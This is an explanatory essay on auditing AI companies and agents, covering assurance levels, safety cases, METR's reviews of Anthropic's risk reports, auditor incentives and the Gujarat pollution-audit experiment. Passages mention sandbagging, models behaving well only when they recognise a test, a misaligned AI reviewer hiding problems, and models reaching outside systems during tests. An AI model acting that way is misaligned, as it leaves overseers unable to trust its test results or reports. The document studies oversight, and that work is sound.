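The highest assurance level in Brundage and colleagues' framework, at which an auditor can rule out material deception by the auditee, would probably need proofs of this kind. A proof shows that a particular model gave particular answers, but somebody still has to decide whether the questions were the right ones, because, as South and colleagues acknowledge, a proven evaluation is only as useful as the evaluation itself. For example, if all 3,000 questions concern motor insurance, even a flawless proof provides no assurance about the model's answers to questions about burst pipes.

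The proof doesn't show that an answer is correct, either. Suppose the claims agent still reads last year's policies. The approved model reasons correctly from the outdated text and misinforms the customer, even though every signature is valid. Adding a fingerprint of the policy files would prove only that the agent uses the same files as in the test, which may also have been last year's.

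## Deep audits of AI companies: assurance levels and safety cases

An auditor usually has to question the people who maintain the claims agent and look at internal records to discover that it reads last year's policies. A deep audit gives outsiders that kind of access. Brundage and colleagues set out the most detailed plan for such audits in January 2026. They designed it for frontier AI developers, the companies whose general-purpose models are at most a year behind the most capable ones. The plan doesn't cover the insurer, because the insurer builds on another company's model. The plan still matters to the insurer, because an audit of its agents is fully credible only if someone has also audited that model.

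### Why the audit covers the whole company

Brundage and colleagues describe four ways the auditor of an AI company can make an abstraction error, mistaking a part for the whole. The auditor may examine the best-behaved product while an internal research model has far more permissions. The tested settings may differ from the ones customers get, or change a week later. Safe parts may combine into an unsafe whole, as the insurer's cancellation and claims agents do. And a company may protect its public service well but store the model's weights carelessly, so a thief could run the model without any safeguards.

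The plan therefore has auditors examine a company's models and systems, its computing hardware and its governance. Records of how the company uses its chips can reveal an undisclosed large training run. Examining governance helps auditors decide how far to trust everything else. For example, if the team that wrote a safety report was also under pressure to release the model quickly, auditors need to recheck the report's figures.

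The audit covers four categories of risk:

- misuse, such as criminals using a model for cyberattacks
- unintended behaviour, such as a model that pursues the wrong goal or makes harmful mistakes
- weak information security, such as the theft of a model or of users' data
- social effects that emerge from use, such as addiction to AI or chatbots that make self-harm easier

In each category, auditors verify the company's claims and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice. Social effects are probably the hardest to audit, because no single transcript shows that a user is becoming addicted.

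There is some evidence that outside scrutiny helps. British and American government institutes tested models before release and found safety problems, which the developers fixed. The case for auditing whole companies, rather than only testing their models, rests mainly on reasoning and on experience in other industries.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

Auditors can check a great deal themselves or take a great deal on trust. The AI Assurance Levels (AALs) grade audits on this basis:

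| Level | Typical length | Main access | What the auditor takes on trust | What the audit can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Tests through an interface, plus a few internal documents | The company's written statements, including those about training | How a particular system behaves |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | A partial view inside key systems, internal records, interviews across the company | That the records and samples are genuine | Whether the company's practices match its claims, barring fraud |
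| AAL-3, high | Several years | A full view inside all models, detailed logs, any area of concern | That nobody has arranged an elaborate deception | How risky the company is as a whole, including subtle errors |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Everything needed to understand the systems, hardware and governance | Very little | How risky the company is, with material deception ruled out |

At AAL-1, auditors test several versions of a model and can switch off the filters that block harmful requests. They read the model's written reasoning, run private tests for dangerous abilities and interview a few key staff. METR (2026), a non-profit that assesses risks from AI, did something similar before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic supplied scores on 212 benchmarks, answered a questionnaire, let METR interview one employee and gave it ten business days of access to the model. METR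 called the result a preliminary assessment, which seems right for two weeks' work based mostly on information from Anthropic.

AAL-2 auditors repeat a sample of the company's own tests to see whether they get the same results. They read release checklists and records of decisions, then ask staff in different departments how the company really makes those decisions. They also look for sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. They compare statistical patterns in the model's answers to check that customers get the audited model, although this often misses a partial substitution. An AAL-2 audit has a good chance of finding an honest mistake but could easily miss a forged log.

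Under AAL-3, a lead auditor stays for years, brings in specialists and may examine anything that looks worrying. The auditors can inspect the internals of every model and receive logs whose origin they can verify cryptographically. AAL-4 adds continuous checks designed to catch a company that is trying to deceive the auditors. Brundage and colleagues call this "treaty-grade" confirmation, a standard that rival governments might accept from each other.

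They recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. AAL-1 was already achievable when they wrote. They expected AAL-2 to become feasible by mid-2026 if companies and auditors invested in standard methods and ways to protect trade secrets. AAL-3 and AAL-4 were not yet technically or organisationally feasible, so they ask governments, philanthropists and the companies to pay for research and early trials.

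An assurance level describes how deep an audit went, not how safe the company is. An AAL-3 audit could establish with high confidence that a company's safeguards are very poor. A developer that advertises "an AAL-2 audit" has not told its customers the result. Developers may also fix problems before the auditor publishes, which is good for safety but means that readers should ask what the auditor originally found.

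Nobody has measured how often an audit at each level gives a false pass, because the levels are defined by access, time and methods. AuditBench could count missed faults because the faults were planted. A company could do the same by planting a falsified test log and seeing whether the auditors notice. Until someone does, "high assurance" is a reasonable guess about what several years of full access would achieve.

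### How a safety case works

A safety case is one way to draw a conclusion from the thousands of documents, test results and interview notes that deep access produces. It is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It divides a top claim into sub-claims that together imply it, and supports each sub-claim with evidence. The writers also list defeaters, which are possible facts that would invalidate a step in the argument.

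Suppose the insurer wants its claims agent to pay small claims without human approval. The top claim is that wrong payments will cost at most $2,000 a day on average. Three sub-claims support it:

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|
| At most 1% of payments are wrong | The agent made no wrong payment in 299 test claims | The testers sent honest claims, but fraudsters will send false ones |
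| No payment exceeds $500 | The payment system blocked all 50 attempts to pay more | The agent could split a large claim into several payments |
| The agent makes at most 400 payments a day | Last year's busiest day had 400 small claims | A storm could bring thousands of claims at once |

If all three sub-claims are true, the top claim follows, because 1% of 400 payments is four, and four payments of $500 make $2,000.

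The defeaters are useful because they show what to change in the payment system. The system can limit the total paid on each claim to $500, which deals with splitting. It can also stop after 400 payments and send the remaining claims to staff, which deals with the storm. After these changes, two of the three sub-claims no longer depend on the agent's judgement or on last year's weather.

Fraud is harder to deal with. The insurer could ask testers to submit false claims, but fraudsters who find a story that works will use it again, so the failure rate in the test would be a poor predictor of the failure rate in real use. It would be safer to let the agent pay only approved repair firms, which leaves a dishonest customer much less to gain. The insurer would then have a better-designed agent and a narrower top claim in its safety case.

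A safety case can be weak even when each of its sub-claims is convincing. If the insurer is 95% confident in each of three sub-claims, its confidence that all three are true could be as low as 85%. The case is also limited by its top claim, which here concerns only wrong payments. That claim would be unaffected if the agent rejected a valid insurance claim because of a false report from the cancellation agent.

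### The objection from confirmation bias

People who write a safety case know the conclusion they want before they begin. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has long objected that this invites confirmation bias, the tendency to notice evidence that supports a belief and overlook evidence against it. Engineers asked to show that an aircraft is safe will look for reasons to think so, so Leveson would rather ask them to show how it could become unsafe.

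The loss of a British Nimrod patrol aircraft in 2006 fits the objection well. The aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. In 2009, an independent review led by Charles Haddon-Cave found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger. The people who prepared it had assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for decades.

Defenders of safety cases reply that the bias exists with or without a written argument and is easier to find with one. A critic can attack one sub-claim at a time. A company can also appoint people whose only job is to propose defeaters, and refuse to approve the case until someone has answered each one. This reply is fairly convincing, but it depends on critics who can see the evidence and are independent, since a team that wants the release will probably list only the defeaters it can answer.

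In May 2026, an outside review by METR (2026) found serious weaknesses in a report that Anthropic had published that February. Anthropic had argued that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research and development was very low, partly based on a survey about how people used the model. METR objected to the survey's small sample, framing and coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR still agreed with the conclusion, but because of evidence that had appeared after the model's release, including METR's own tests. It would probably have disagreed based on the original report alone.

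*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) raises a different objection. Cotra, who works at METR but writes in a personal capacity, thinks AI companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague to verify or disprove. There are also no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. Cotra wants outsiders to investigate the major questions as scientists do and publish as much of their evidence as possible. The insurer's case avoids this problem because a payment is easy to count, whereas the claim that a model would not try to escape human control is much harder to break into parts that anyone can test.

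### OpenAI adopts safety cases

In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. Ideally, these documents would be full safety cases, but OpenAI called that an "aspirational north star" because it is harder to argue rigorously about AI models than about aircraft or nuclear plants. Its early guidelines cover technical safeguards, working practices and incident investigation.

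By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* had introduced safety cases and required a review before a model moves from research to staff use, and again before release. Starting with training makes sense after the Hugging Face break-in, which happened during internal testing, but it makes the safety case harder to argue because the model doesn't fully exist yet. Much of the evidence has to come from earlier models and from the barriers around the new one.

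### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, contains a long argument structured much like a safety case. The section on misalignment, in which a model pursues aims that its developer did not intend, rests on eight claims. For instance, Anthropic claims that its models are unlikely to have "strong covert capabilities", that the expected harm from known misalignment is low, and that safeguards would probably prevent several kinds of misalignment from causing a catastrophe.

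The third claim is that a model is "very unlikely" to have severe misalignment that affects its behaviour everywhere and is still unknown to Anthropic. Four sub-claims support it, based on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, the way Anthropic trained these models, and its alignment tests. Each sub-claim is only that such misalignment is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

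Together they can support the stronger claim if their errors are independent, but they add much less if they share a weakness, as a filter and a human reviewer may. Evaluation awareness might be such a weakness, because a model that behaves well whenever it recognises a test could distort both the new alignment tests and the experience with earlier models. Anthropic lists as a limitation of its argument that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes.

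METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) appeared on 20 October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted it, but made no redactions.

Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July 2026, as Anthropic had claimed. But they agreed mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. That reason will weaken as models become more capable, whereas good safeguards could keep working.

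Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk if there had been one. This is a serious criticism, because a finding of low risk means little if the same methods would have produced it when the risk was high. Examples left out of the public version also led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

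The review does not fit neatly into the assurance levels. The reviewers saw an unredacted internal argument, which belongs to AAL-2, but they ran no tests of their own, which even AAL-1 requires. They read one document in depth and still found problems that an ISO/IEC 42001 auditor would have had little reason to look for.

METR went further in a study of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. This time Anthropic shared a private version of its Risk Report and extensive other data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

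Greater access made the public result harder to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative because the details could help other AI developers move faster. That concern is fair, but the redactions leave readers relying on METR's judgement, which Cotra hopes to avoid. METR did publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers at least know where the gaps are.

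### From one release to regular reviews

Outside reviews of this kind are recent. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined Anthropic's argument that two of its models posed little risk of sabotage. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI over one month. In a progress report that June, METR (2026) concluded that assessing a company periodically looks much more promising for misalignment risks than assessing one model when it goes on sale.

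With periodic reviews, a company may train a much more capable model the week after the auditors leave and use it internally for months before they return. Brundage and colleagues therefore want major changes to trigger extra reviews.

### A prototype for ordinary companies

The insurer needs a smaller assurance process. Kim and colleagues designed a third-party one for organisations that build or use AI systems of any kind. It has four parts. A responsibility matrix sets out who should do what at each stage of a system's life. An interview guide has questions for everyone involved, including managers, developers, users and the people affected by the system's decisions. A maturity matrix rates the work and its results against good practice, and a report template ends with recommendations.

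At the insurer, the assessor might ask who replaces the policy database when the policies change, and the engineers and the product team might each say that the other does it. Two short interviews would reveal this disagreement, which the 3,000 tests and the signed fingerprints in the earlier examples would have missed.

The researchers tried the process on two real systems. One tags business documents at a large private company, and the other helps a public agency allocate housing assistance. They also interviewed six experts in AI assurance, auditing or governance. They found early evidence that different organisations can use the process and that it can uncover problems specific to a system. They also learned that the process has to be flexible and that the timing of an assessment matters.

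This is better evidence than most audit frameworks have, but there is not much of it. The designers of the process also ran both trials, so it is unclear whether other assessors would find the same problems. Expert approval in interviews does not show that a method works. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether better processes cause better outcomes, and call for larger and longer studies.

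### What software can do and what needs experts

Reading records is the easiest part of a deep audit to automate. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases where Claude models had gained access to real outside systems during tests. The company scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million flagged transcripts. A person spending two minutes on each would need more than 300,000 hours, or about 150 years of full-time work.

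The search found the four incidents that Anthropic already knew about and no others as serious. That is reassuring, but it is weak evidence of accuracy, because a search that caught only half of all incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time.

In an earlier, smaller search, Anthropic used an AI agent to look through about 141,000 transcripts, but the search missed a set from tests with internet access. These transcripts contained the fourth incident, and Anthropic noticed them only because it had to assemble material for METR, an outside organization.

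Software can also rerun a company's internal tests, watch for changes in settings and compare hundreds of documents for contradictions. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI could summarise material too sensitive to show the auditors directly. This would protect trade secrets, but the auditors would depend on the summary and would need to know who chose the model that wrote it. Anthropic included a review by Claude in its risk report. Such a review might well catch a miscounted survey answer, but it is much weaker evidence on whether Claude models are misaligned, since a misaligned reviewer might hide the problem.

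Experts still have to decide what could go wrong, what evidence would reveal it and what an ambiguous result means. More data doesn't always settle these questions. In the study of AI research at Anthropic, much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very uncertain about it. Interviews also need a skilled person who can notice when an engineer avoids a question and ask it again in another way.

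Few people can do this work for the leading developers, and the same organisations appear repeatedly. METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's reports and run the four-company pilot. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce as the four outside groups that will work inside OpenAI. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors form consortia and hire subcontractors, so that a specialist in computer security doesn't also have to be an expert on model training. That would let existing experts work on more audits, but training new ones will take longer than adding computers to search more transcripts.

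## Who pays and checks the auditor

Training more experts would not remove a conflict of interest that affects every method of auditing. The insurer chooses its auditor, pays the fee and decides whether to hire the same firm next year. An auditor that keeps finding faults may lose the client to one that finds fewer. In money terms, a false pass is worth it to the auditor if:

value of the client's future business > chance of discovery × loss if discovered

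Suppose the auditor expects to earn $30,000 a year from the insurer for five years, or $150,000 in total. If a false pass has a 5% chance of being discovered and would then cost the auditor $1 million in penalties and lost clients, the expected loss is only $50,000. At a 20% chance, the expected loss is $200,000, which is more than the insurer's fees, so the auditor is better off reporting honestly.

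Newer methods change how an auditor can be lenient. In a checklist audit, the auditor can accept a test report without opening it. With an auditing agent, the auditor can write seed instructions that give the system being audited few chances to misbehave. With live monitoring, the auditor can agree to a generous threshold. A cryptographic proof makes it very hard to forge a result, but someone still chooses what to test. None of these choices requires a false statement, so they are hard to punish.

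The insurer can also get a lenient audit from honest auditors by shopping around. Suppose ten firms judge borderline cases differently, and each has a 30% chance of passing a particular agent. There is a 97% chance that at least one would pass it, and the insurer can hire that firm if it can find out informally what each would conclude.

There is evidence that who pays the auditor matters. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites a comparison of two credit rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. Their ratings of the same companies differed more when the agency paid by the companies plausibly had more business at stake. The paper also cites psychologists who suggest that auditors deeply involved in a client's interests cannot stay impartial even if they try.

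### The Gujarat experiment

Duflo and colleagues then tested what happens when a company no longer chooses or pays its auditor. Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required highly polluting factories to submit a yearly environmental audit. The factory hires an audit firm, which visits three times a year to measure its air and water pollution and reports to the state regulator.

The system had good safeguards on paper. Audit teams needed science or engineering degrees and a new certificate every two years. A team could audit at most 15 plants a year, a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could ban auditors who filed false reports. But factories paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $500) on average for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors were probably skipping some measurements.

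The experiment covered 473 factories over two years. About half kept the old system. For the others, the researchers made four changes:

- They assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
- They paid the auditor from a central pool, at a flat rate of 45,000 rupees in the first year.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning. The researchers call these visits back-checks.
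- In the second year, the auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The researchers also arranged back-checks at some factories under the old system, without telling the auditors. At those factories, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Many of the reported readings were just below the limit, where they would attract less suspicion than very low ones.

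Auditors were 80% less likely to file such a false report under the new system, where factories could not dismiss them. Fifteen audit firms worked under both systems in the second year. The improvement remained when the researchers compared each firm's work under the two systems, so differences between firms do not explain it.

The factories' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, a modest amount compared with the differences between factories. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories. Their owners had the most to fear from an accurate report, because Gujarat's regulator reserves its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a factory's electricity, for readings far above the limit.

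This is much stronger evidence than exists for most ideas in AI auditing, because Duflo and colleagues randomly chose which factories got the changes and measured pollution as well as paperwork. But they introduced the changes as a package and cannot say how much each contributed. They argue that the changes depend on each other. For example, if auditors were not randomly assigned to factories, a reputation for leniency would still win them business, and without back-checks, a factory could bribe a well-paid auditor. They also warn that the results may not apply to other industries.

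The system would be fairly easy to copy for the insurer's agents. An insurance regulator could collect a fee from every insurer, assign testing firms at random and have a second firm repeat a fifth of the tests. If an auditor falsified ten results, the second firm would have an 89% chance of repeating at least one of them. Back-checks should also be more precise for software than for factories, because a factory's pollution can change between visits while a stored copy of an agent stays the same.

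Randomly assigning auditors is harder with frontier AI developers, because few groups can audit them and each needs time to learn how a company works. A shared fund and back-checks would still be possible, but they would cost more. In Gujarat, the new fee was almost twice the old price, not counting the back-checks.

### The allegations against Delve

Delve is an American start-up that sells software for quickly obtaining SOC 2 reports and similar documents. It reached a valuation of $300 million, according to *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026) in The Tech, MIT's student newspaper. In March 2026, an anonymous author who had been a Delve client accused it of producing fake audits.

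*Delve* (DeepDelver, 2026) analyses leaked documents that include 494 SOC 2 reports, some of them drafts. In 493 of the reports, the section that should describe the company's own system contains the same sentence about security software. DeepDelver alleges that all 259 Type II reports in the leak contain the same tests and conclusions, and that the company Delve wrote the conclusions before an auditor had looked at the evidence.

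DeepDelver also alleges that Delve's platform offered ready-made minutes of board meetings that had never happened, a list of ten standard risks and reports of invented security incidents. The client only had to click to accept them. Delve advertised its use of AI, but DeepDelver found mostly templates and forms in the product, and almost no AI.

Delve's founders, Karun Kaushik and Selin Kocalar, deny the allegations. In a video on 3 April, they called the posts a "coordinated smear campaign" and a cyberattack, and Kaushik said the posts mixed fabricated claims with selected screenshots and data taken out of context. DeepDelver had also alleged that Delve steered most customers to a few audit firms. Delve replied that customers can choose their auditors and that the firms in its network are widely used, according to IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026).

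Y Combinator, the start-up accelerator that had backed Delve, removed it from its directory. Kocalar described this as "parting ways". The removal does not establish that the allegations are true, and Corporate Compliance Insights, a trade publication, stresses that they remain unproven.

If the leaked reports are genuine, some of the repetition is innocent. Many small companies rent the same cloud servers and use the same security software, so their reports could share a lot of text. Identical findings are harder to explain. According to DeepDelver, all 259 Type II reports state that the auditor could not test how the company announces significant staff changes because there had been none. If each company had a 10% chance of such a change during the period, the chance that all 259 had none would be less than one in 500 billion. At a 1% chance per company, it would be about 7%. The argument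 therefore depends on how often small companies make such changes, which is probably quite often.

The price DeepDelver describes is also low for the promised work. Delve allegedly began at $15,000 for a SOC 2 package and came down to $6,000, including an ISO 27001 security certification and a 200-hour penetration test (a simulated attack by experts). Even if the full $6,000 went to the penetration test, that would be only $30 an hour. In Gujarat, too, an audit was priced below the cost of doing it properly. A buyer can notice a price this low without seeing the auditor's files.

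Customers may have had little reason to look closely. *Delve into compliance theatre*, an episode of the podcast Complex Systems, describes such compliance regimes as "intentionally viral". A company that needs a SOC 2 report will usually ask its own suppliers for one too. Its purchasing department wants a document to file, the supplier wants to provide one quickly, and neither has much to gain from an exception deep in the report. The insurer is in this position when it asks the software firm for a SOC 2 report.

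Whatever is true of Delve, automation makes this kind of failure easy. Software can check whether employees' laptops are encrypted, but it can also write that they are without checking, and a reader of the report cannot tell which it did. A buyer should therefore ask for a few of the underlying records, with dates, and compare them with the report.

### Accountants checking accountants

The AICPA, the accountants' institute behind SOC 2, has since told its peer reviewers, who check accounting firms' work, to look for copied SOC 2 reports. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* (2026) explains the guidance, which went out in May. It does not name Delve, so it is not a ruling on the allegations. But Carl Mayes, an AICPA vice president, says in the article that some firms rely too heavily on outside SOC platforms and use too little professional judgement.

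The AICPA warns that one SOC 2 file is often too little to reveal whether a firm tailors its audits to each client. If a reviewer sees signs of risk, such as an unreasonably short schedule, they may pick several audits, often about five, from different partners at the firm and compare them with each other and with the previous year's reports. The audits count as "nonconforming" if different clients have identical risk assessments, sample sizes and tests because the firm did not consider each client's own risks. The firm may then have to change its quality controls or let an outsider review its finished work.

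In some cases, a specialist also checks a peer reviewer's conclusion by repeating part of the work. The Journal of Accountancy reports that this programme has improved the performance of both firms and reviewers, but the AICPA runs the programme and the article gives no figures.

Comparing reports is cheap and would probably catch an auditor who signs the same template hundreds of times. It is weaker than a back-check because the reviewer mostly reads documents, whereas the engineers in Gujarat went to the factory and measured the pollution again. To avoid detection, an auditor could have a language model write 259 different descriptions of tests that nobody ran. To catch that, someone has to visit a few of the audited companies and repeat the tests.

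### Assessors inside AI companies

In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff access similar to its own employees'. It compared them to bank examiners who work full-time inside a bank. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

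OpenAI announced its own arrangement in November with four groups of "embedded assessors," again including METR. Each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay before publication.

The case for this access is strong, especially after the Hugging Face break-in. Someone who works in the building can read the incident log, question the engineer who wrote it and notice that a safeguard exists only in a slide presentation. Resident staff can also follow a model through training instead of first examining it a few days before release.

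The main worry is capture, in which an assessor gradually comes to serve the interests of the company it assesses. After a year of shared meetings, the assessor may agree with the engineers that a risky shortcut is a reasonable response to a deadline. Capture can happen without money. A research group that depends on a company's models and internal data has a lot to lose if the company ends the arrangement. In the inequality above, the value of future access replaces future fees.

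The comparison with bank examiners is weak on this point. A bank examiner works for a public authority and the bank cannot tell the examiner to leave, whereas METR is at Anthropic because Anthropic invited it.

So far, METR has been willing to criticise its host, and published its critical review of Anthropic's risk report five days after the October announcement. That is good evidence against capture at the start of the arrangement, but weak evidence about the third or fifth year. Rotating the staff might help a little, but Gujarat's old rules limited an audit firm to three years in a row at one factory, and the auditors still filed many false reports.

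The two companies' rights over publication also matter. Redacting passwords or training methods is reasonable, but a reader can't tell whether a paragraph was removed because it was dangerous or because it was embarrassing. METR partly addressed this in its October assessment of AI research at Anthropic by including a table of the evidence it could not discuss. It would be better to let a regulator read the complete report and confirm that the redactions were justified.

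Delays also need a limit. If OpenAI asks for two months and releases a new model in the meantime, the published finding describes a model that many customers no longer use. The delay would do less harm if the assessor could immediately disclose, in one sentence, that it has a serious finding.

OpenAI's use of four groups may be an advantage, because four organisations are harder to influence than one. But if each examines a different subject, nobody can notice that one of them has become lenient. OpenAI could occasionally ask two groups to answer the same question separately. This would work much like a back-check and would also measure how well the assessors agree.

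### Who may call themselves independent

On 29 September 2026, the White House released an accord with some of the largest AI companies. It calls on developers to monitor risks, set up internal controls and bring in outside auditors or evaluators to assess whether the controls work. Desai points out that the accord does not define who qualifies as an auditor or evaluator, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. One developer could bring in a team with months of internal access, another could hire the consultants who designed its controls, and both could say they had kept the commitment.

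Desai wants minimum qualifications for assessors, disclosure of commercial relationships before work begins and an independent review of the assessors' quality. These demands are sensible, but Schellman would also benefit from them because it already holds the accreditations that such rules might require. Rules copied directly from financial audit could exclude research groups that know far more about AI models than an accounting firm does. Desai accepts that neither technical evaluators nor assurance professionals are automatically qualified to assess every part of an AI system, and warns that an expensive process would shut out smaller developers.

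American laws mostly still let companies choose and pay their own auditors. Illinois' SB 315 requires a large frontier developer to hire a third party for its yearly audit, so the developer still has a client's influence over the auditor. New York City's rules for audits of hiring tools define independence to exclude anyone who helped develop, distribute or use the tool, and anyone who has a job at the employer or vendor or a financial interest in either. This prevents the most obvious conflicts of interest, but an employer can still choose and pay a lenient auditor.

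Britain has approached the problem by trying to build a market. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counts more than 524 companies in the country's AI assurance market, worth about £1.01 billion to the economy in 2024. The department expects that figure to grow by about 30% a year and exceed £18.8 billion by 2035 if the government can remove barriers to AI adoption. Independent firms make up a relatively small part of the market, and the roadmap aims to support them. The government's website now labels the roadmap as published by the previous government, so the plans may change.

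More auditors would help with the shortage, but competition between them does not necessarily make audits better. In Gujarat, audit firms competed so hard on price that it fell below the cost of taking the measurements. A larger market needs some way for buyers to recognise good work, or they will choose whichever auditor will pass them for the least money.

One way to check auditors is to have another body oversee them. After large accounting scandals, the US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 placed the auditors of public companies under a non-profit corporation, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. The Board decides who may audit public companies, investigates bad audits and sets fines. An equivalent for AI could keep a register of auditors, draw a random sample of their audits and repeat some of the tests. Bad audits would then be more likely to be discovered, and auditors would have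 more to lose if the body could remove them from the register.

Such a body would still leave the audited company paying the auditor, as Sarbanes-Oxley did. Duflo and colleagues wrote in 2013 that they knew of no enacted reform that had fundamentally changed the incentives of third-party auditors. Companies would probably resist losing the right to choose who sees their secrets. As a compromise, a developer could reject an assigned auditor once if it published its reason.

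### Whether companies act on the findings

An honest audit does little good if nobody responds to it. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (November 2026) examined how AI companies had reacted to outside evaluations. It covered 449 reports from government institutes, universities and evaluation organisations, published between March 2023 and August 2026, which contained 1,120 distinct findings. Of these, 211 described a possible safety hazard in an identifiable company or model.

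The researchers classed 179 of the 211 findings as significant risks and searched for a public response from the company to each. They counted any specific and proportionate measure that the company publicly linked to the finding, such as a new safeguard, a change to the model or a restriction on access. They found none for 154 of the 179 (86%). Governments took up 40 of the 211 findings in some form, but only one case involved binding action.

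The 86% may include risks that developers fixed quietly, or fixed without mentioning who found them, perhaps because a public admission could help someone sue. If developers had privately fixed half of the 154, the share they ignored would be 43%. Nobody outside the companies knows the real number, which is itself a serious problem because a customer who reads about a fault can't find out whether it still exists.

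In Gujarat, accurate reports led to cleaner factories because the owners expected the regulator to act on them. Under the old system, the regulator barely read the audits because it thought they were so unreliable, which gave the factories even less reason to pay for good ones. The same could happen in AI auditing if evaluators publish hundreds of findings and few have visible results.

Under the White House accord, as Desai describes it, the developer's internal teams deal with the risks that assessors identify, and an independent board committee oversees the response. This may get faults fixed, but it doesn't let outsiders check whether they were. The Belfer Center researchers, who compared AI with industries such as food, drugs and transport, recommend formal procedures for companies to respond to a finding and for someone to verify the repair.

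The insurer could write such a procedure into its audit contract. If the auditor got the claims agent to make an unauthorised payment, the insurer would have 14 days to explain what it had changed. The auditor would then try several variations of the trick, in case the engineers had blocked only the original wording. The published report would list the finding as fixed, disputed or still open.

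## Coverage, cost and reliability compared on one set of systems

Before the insurer can write such a contract, it has to decide which kinds of audit to buy. Its 200 agents go through 5,200 versions a year and handle 365 million conversations. The published prices come from different countries and kinds of AI system, so the totals below are rough. They also depend on these assumptions:

- An hour of anyone's work costs $50, and a pound is worth $1.30.
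- A person needs two minutes to check a conversation.
- The agents fail in 0.1% of conversations. The judge model catches 80% of the failures and wrongly flags 1% of good answers.
- One update in ten is high-risk, such as a new model or permission to make payments.

### Checklists and certificates

If a checklist takes two working days per agent (also an assumption), it costs $800, or $160,000 for all 200 agents. Filling in one per agent each year covers 200 of the 5,200 versions, or 3.8%. Filling in one for every version would cost $4.2 million, so checklists are cheap mainly because companies rarely fill them in.

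Certification covers even fewer versions. The International Accreditation Forum (IAF, 2023) sets the minimum number of sites a certifying body must visit when a company has many similar sites, such as bank branches. The minimum is the square root of the number of sites at the first audit and 0.6 times the square root at each yearly surveillance audit, both rounded up. If the certifying body treated each agent as a site, it would examine 15 agents in the first year and nine in each of the next two. At one version each, the 15 agents would account for 0.29% of the year's versions.

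Treating agents as sites is a generous assumption, because IAF allows sampling only where the sites do very similar work, and an agent that pays claims does different work from one that explains travel policies. Where sites differ, the certifying body has to visit all of them at first, which here would mean 200 agents, and 30% in each surveillance year, which would mean 60.

An ISO/IEC 42001 audit would leave little time for that. Sensiba's *Calculating Headcount for ISO/IEC 42001 Audits*, a guide from an audit firm, reproduces the table of audit days in ISO/IEC 42006. For the 30 people who run the insurer's agents, the table gives 6 days if the company only uses AI and 11.5 if it has several roles, such as developing and using it. If auditors spent all 11.5 days on the agents, they would have about six hours for each of 15 agents or 28 minutes for each of 200, and no time to interview managers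 or write the report.

The published fees come from companies that sell compliance software. ISMS.online's *What Does ISO 42001 Certification Actually Cost?* gives £5,000 to £21,000 for the two stages of the first audit and £1,500 to £5,000 for each surveillance audit. SureCloud's *ISO 42001 Certification* gives £10,000 to £20,000 for the external audit, up to £10,000 for a preliminary review and up to £30,000 for help setting up the management system. At the top of SureCloud's ranges, with two surveillance audits added, the insurer would pay £70,000 over three years, or about $30,000 a year, not counting its own staff's time. These vendors gain if customers think preparation is hard, so their figures for audit fees are probably more reliable than their figures for preparation.

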